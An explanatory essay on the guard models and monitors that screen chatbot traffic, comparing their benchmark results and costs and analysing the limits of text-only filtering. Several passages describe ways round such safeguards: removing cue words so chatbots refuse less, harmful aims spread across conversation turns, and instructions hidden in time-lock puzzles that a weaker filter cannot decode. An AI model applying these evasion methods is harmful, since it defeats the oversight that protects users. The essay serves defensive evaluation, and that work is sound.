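Most guard models learn one list of harms during training. According to *Opir* (2026), Meta made the first Llama Guard in 2023 by training a general language model on examples in six categories. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 3 but only four for ShieldGemma: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. Fraud is not among the four, which may help explain why ShieldGemma missed so many of ExpGuard's specialist prompts.

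Llama Guard receives its list of categories as part of the input, so a developer can edit the list. But the model learned to judge texts by Meta's definitions and may not apply a new one reliably. *TRACE* classifies Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard as not supporting custom categories.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that reason about whatever policy the developer supplies with each text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for services used by teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

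The main advantage is that a developer can respond to a new kind of harm by editing the written policy the model reads. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, says that retraining a conventional classifier for a new policy could take months. He reports taking about an hour to make a filter for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs, using CoPE, a model that reads the policy at run time. Willner co-founded the company that sells this service, and he had tested the filter only on the examples he used to develop it. He says the method suits policies on which people can reach reasonable agreement, but may not suit very subjective categories.

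A policy about intent often requires that kind of judgement. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the note for the auditors is meant to conceal a fraud or only to avoid an awkward conversation. If it doesn't define the boundary between the two, the model can't settle the question by reading the policy more carefully.

OpenAI's results show only modest gains on familiar kinds of harm. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard an F1 of 82.9 per cent on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data. The general model that the larger version is based on scored 80.4 per cent without the extra safety training. In the ExpGuard comparison, OpenAI's and Azure's moderation endpoints scored two to four points below gpt-oss-safeguard on the same data, although differences in set-up could explain part of the gap. These texts mostly involve harms that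 the endpoints already cover, so they are a poor test of how well a model applies an unfamiliar policy.

According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company might therefore do better with a dedicated classifier if it has such examples of fraud requests, and could start with a written policy if it doesn't.

### What does the extra judgement cost?

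The computation a transformer needs for each token grows roughly with its number of parameters. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, about 73 times as many as the 110 million in the standard BERT network. It also has to process the policy, so if a message has 30 tokens and the policy and instructions have 600, it processes 21 times as many tokens as a classifier that receives only the message. Together, these differences mean each check would take about 1,500 times as much computation.

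Developers can reduce this by storing the calculations for the policy, which are the same for every message. But a reasoning model also writes its reasoning one token at a time before it gives a verdict, and each token requires another pass through the network. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can take considerable time and computing power.

In Li and Liu's measurements, a small injection detector was about 50 times as fast as Llama Guard 3. Willner claims that CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters, takes less than 200 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card. That would be fast enough for many chat services, but the figure comes from the model's maker.

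*SoK* (2025), which compares defences against jailbreaks, found that no tool was best on all of detection, delay, memory use and false alarms. Prompt-Guard had the best combined score, but its detection results suggested gaps in what it catches. GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving a verdict, defended better but was much less efficient.

Small classifiers can also do well if developers train them for the right task. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) trained classifiers built on BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2 to detect jailbreaks. These classifiers outperformed some defences that need more compute, including on datasets not used in their training. The paper recommends them as a low-compute alternative only if public datasets represent the variety of real jailbreaks well enough.

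### From GuardBench to the newer comparisons

Bassani and Sanchez's *GuardBench* (2024) compared 13 models on 40 datasets. The models included toxicity classifiers, such as Detoxify, and guard models, including several versions of Llama Guard. A general instruction-following model of similar size did about as well as the specialised guard models, though it had not been trained for the task.

Newer models have since joined the GuardBench leaderboard. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of 85 and 86 per cent across the 40 datasets for the company's four best Granite Guardian models. The NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76 and 82 per cent. IBM was reporting its own models' results, but it did not design the benchmark.

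Harsh and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 79,331 texts from four sources. They left out Detoxify but included EthicalEye, a small multilingual toxicity classifier. The first four columns of figures below show the percentage of unsafe texts each model caught. The last column shows the percentage of safe texts it flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | BeaverTails | RealToxicityPrompts | Safe texts flagged |
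|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 100.0 | 54.5 | 94.8 | 80.1 | 46.0 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 66.6 | 33.2 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 81.6 | 89.0 | 65.3 | 37.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 92.2 | 92.9 | 63.1 | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 80.6 | 83.1 | 36.3 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| EthicalEye (0.27B) | 6.8 | 23.4 | 30.8 | 71.5 | 35.8 |

Every guard model caught most of the harmful requests to chatbots in HarmBench, while EthicalEye caught only 7 of 103. On RealToxicityPrompts, which contains snippets of ordinary web text, EthicalEye did better than every guard model in the table except Qwen3Guard.

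The labels explain much of this reversal. Harsh and colleagues labelled the RealToxicityPrompts texts by their Perspective scores rather than by hand, counting a text as unsafe if it scored above 0.5, so a model did well on them by agreeing with Perspective. These texts make up 73 per cent of the unsafe texts and all of the safe ones. If Perspective missed a politely worded insult and a guard model caught it, the guard model's correct answer would count as a false alarm.

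Over the whole test, Qwen3Guard caught 84 per cent of the unsafe texts, Llama Guard 33 per cent and gpt-oss-safeguard 25 per cent. Harsh and colleagues call the last two dangerously conservative. That is too strong, because both models caught at least 80 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and most of their misses were texts that only Perspective had judged unsafe. A more serious weakness is that gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 36 per cent of the unsafe texts in BeaverTails, which people labelled, though this may partly reflect the policies that Harsh and colleagues wrote for the model.

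They also suggest that Llama Guard relies on keywords, because it missed 19 per cent of texts in explicit categories and 83 per cent in implicit ones. But the second figure closely matches the average of its miss rates for harassment, threats and profanity, and profanity is not really implicit. Llama Guard may miss profanity because it doesn't treat swearing as a safety problem.

The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which put the model in first place. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have fallen from 84 to 47 per cent and its precision would have risen from 69 to 89 per cent, leaving it in tenth place. Anyone comparing two guard models therefore needs to know how each evaluator treated borderline verdicts.

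### Why benchmark scores may flatter guard models

Most guard models in the table did very well on HarmBench, but its requests may be unusually easy to recognise. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) analysed the wording of HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections that many other safety tests draw on. They listed the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases across both, and found an unusual number of triggering cues. Some cues are alarming in themselves, such as "steal", while others are neutral words that together reveal a bad aim, such as "without getting caught".

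An embezzler has little reason to say that he doesn't want to get caught. A guard model that reacted mainly to such phrases could therefore score well on these collections and still miss his request.

The researchers then measured how much the requests repeat one another. They used a small language model to convert each request into a list of numbers, then calculated how closely each pair of lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. Over 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to at least one other request at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11 per cent were at a threshold of 0.99.

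Keeping one request from each group of near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.9 shrank AdvBench from 520 requests to 207. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 per cent of its requests were unique, against nearly 94 per cent of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A tool that recognises one request in a large group will probably recognise the others too, so a recall figure from all 520 rests on less varied evidence than 520 distinct requests would provide.

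The case against HarmBench is weaker. At a threshold of 0.85, 16 per cent of its requests had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5 per cent of a matching sample of mathematics problems. The paper also keeps all 200 HarmBench requests at a threshold of 0.9, but elsewhere reports that only about 85 per cent were unique at that threshold.

Similarity scores can also exaggerate duplication, since two requests may differ by only one important word. Golchin and Wetter assert that real attackers rarely use overt language, but they did not compare the collections with a sample of real attacks. Many abusive users are open about what they want, so AdvBench may represent them reasonably well but careful attackers badly.

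Chatbots refused the requests far less often after Golchin and Wetter removed the cues. The study didn't test guard models, but developers often train and test these models on similar collections of requests, so they probably have the same weakness.

A guard model's training data may also have included the test questions or close copies of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models on prompts from public benchmarks and on new ones. It reports a 57.2 per cent drop in performance on the new prompts and suggests that this overlap may have occurred. The drop could also have occurred because the new prompts were harder.

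Guard models can also do badly on harms outside the list they learned. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on material based on 27 rules from the European Union's AI Act. The first Llama Guard had an average F1 of 0.13 and Llama Guard 2 had 0.48. The smallest Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.50, and its scores for individual rules ranged only from 0.47 to 0.55. If half of the texts broke a rule, flipping a coin would also give an F1 of about 0.5, so this model may hardly have distinguished violations from acceptable texts. The same size of Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6 per cent of the harmful medical queries in Li and colleagues' test, so a high score on one kind of harm is poor evidence of how well a model will do on another.

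### Can a monitor follow a whole conversation?

Harm that builds up over several messages requires a tool that remembers the earlier ones. The audit by Pratap and colleagues that tested perplexity filters also tested a monitor that checks the conversation after every turn. The auditors took the general design from earlier research but chose their own rule for raising an alarm. After each turn i, the monitor updates a running total G:

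Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the turn's score in an attack divided by its probability in a harmless conversation. The total starts at 0 and never falls below it. If each turn's score is three times as likely in an attack, each turn adds ln 3, about 1.1. With an alarm threshold of 3, the monitor would stop the conversation at the third turn, when the total reaches 3.3. If each score is equally likely in both, each turn adds 0 and the monitor never raises an alarm.

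The auditors tested the monitor on 6,000 conversations, 1,000 with each of six chatbots. Each conversation had a harmful aim spread over four turns. The attack succeeded in 2,526 of the conversations.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| Attack did not succeed | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| All | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The monitor's recall was 12.1 per cent (306 of 2,526). The audit counts the 523 alarms in the second row as false positives, a rate of 15.1 per cent. But the paper describes no separate set of harmless conversations, so these alarms appear to be for attacks that the chatbot resisted. The 15.1 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt innocent users. An alarm about a failed attack is correct if the monitor's job is to detect intent. If all 6,000 conversations were attacks, the monitor detected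 13.8 per cent of them.

The monitor's alarm rate was also a poor guide to how vulnerable a chatbot was. The monitor raised an alarm in 26.8 per cent of conversations with Gemma 4, where 21.0 per cent of attacks succeeded, but in only 12.7 per cent of those with DeepSeek-R1, where 75.7 per cent succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 of the audit's single-message attacks, so a good result on separate messages is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks in a conversation.

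A keyword list scored half of the conversations and a language model scored the other half, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. Keywords could hardly detect a disguised aim, so the pooled result may understate the language model's recall. If the successful attacks were split evenly and the language model made all 306 detections, its recall would still be only about 24 per cent.

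The earlier research reported a 93 per cent success rate for its monitor on its own test conversations. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the individual steps in those conversations looked more suspicious. Their own alarm rule may also have contributed to the difference, because it adds up evidence from separate turns. If two questions each score zero, their total is zero even when the combination reveals malicious intent. A guard model that judged the full transcript at each turn might detect the combination, but the audit did not test one in that way.

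### When two people send the same words

If an embezzler and an auditor's trainee send the same message after the same earlier conversation, any text classifier gives both messages the same score, which limits what a filter can achieve from text alone. The table uses invented figures to show how often embezzlers and their honest colleagues might send three kinds of request. To keep the example simple, everyone who makes the same kind of request uses the same words.

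| Request | Embezzlers | Honest colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asks openly for help hiding a theft | 10% | 0% |
| Asks for a note to keep auditors from asking about missing money | 30% | 1% |
| Asks how auditors choose which records to check | 60% | 99% |

A filter that flags the first two requests has a recall of 40 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. To catch the remaining embezzlers, it would have to flag the third request, and then it would flag all their colleagues as well. In general, if h(x) is the share of harmful requests with the text x and b(x) is the share of harmless ones, the largest possible gap between a filter's recall and its false positive rate is:

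Σₓ max(0, h(x) − b(x))

In the example, this is 10 + 29 + 0, or 39 percentage points. ShieldGemma or Detoxify may be far below the limit for a particular service, in which case a better model would help a lot. Once a filter reaches the limit, only information from outside the text can improve it.

Even when a text contains evidence of harm, a filter may not be able to extract it in time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are mathematical problems designed to take at least a set amount of computation to solve by any known method. An attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the chatbot has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't.

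Several assumptions limit the practical reach of this result:

- The filter has much less computing power than the chatbot. A guard model as powerful as the chatbot would not meet this condition.
- Time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. This is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography, but nobody has proved it.
- The chatbot can and will decode the hidden instruction. The theorem shows that such models exist, not that every commercial chatbot is one of them.
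- The attacker deliberately encodes the request. The theorem doesn't apply to an embezzler who asks for help in plain English.

The paper also describes a setting in which, under other cryptographic assumptions, filtering the answers is intractable. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe alone, and that the model's own judgement has to be part of its protection. This is a strong argument against relying on a low-compute filter in front of a powerful chatbot to stop every determined attacker, but it doesn't show how many ordinary harmful requests a filter will catch.

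### What can answers, accounts and identity add?

Checking the chatbot's answer as well as the request gives the filter more text to judge. Artificial Analysis says this is especially useful when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. For example, a short, vague question that reveals nothing may lead to an answer with detailed instructions for a fraud. Artificial Analysis adds that one guard model can check both the request and the answer in a single call.

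Guard models do reasonably well at judging answers in general test sets. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores averaged across five test sets, weighted by size, of 64.4 per cent for Llama Guard 4, 77.9 for WildGuard, 81.1 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode and 81.4 for Roblox Guard. Scores can vary widely between test sets. Llama Guard 4 scored 89.0 per cent on one and 43.7 on another.

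Checking the answer can prevent harm without identifying the user's aim when the content, such as instructions for making a poison, is too dangerous to give anyone. But an explanation of how auditors choose records is useful to both trainees and embezzlers. Both would get the same answer, so checking it can't show which of them asked.

Account history can sometimes help separate malicious users from honest ones who ask the same question. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 people who ask how auditors choose records are embezzlers, and that embezzlers are 20 times as likely as the others to have asked earlier how to alter a recorded payment. The chance that someone who has asked both questions is an embezzler is then about 9 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent for everyone who asks about auditors. This might justify a closer look, but about ten in eleven people with that history would be honest. A new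 account has no history, and someone who divides requests between accounts or services leaves only part of the evidence in each.

Identity checks can establish facts that a text can't prove, such as whether a user really works for a security firm, but they don't prove the user's purpose. An embezzler in a finance department can truthfully confirm his name, employer and job, and the job may be what gives him access to the money. Stricter checks would also exclude honest people who can't document their role or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who wants to understand a suspected fraud before reporting it.
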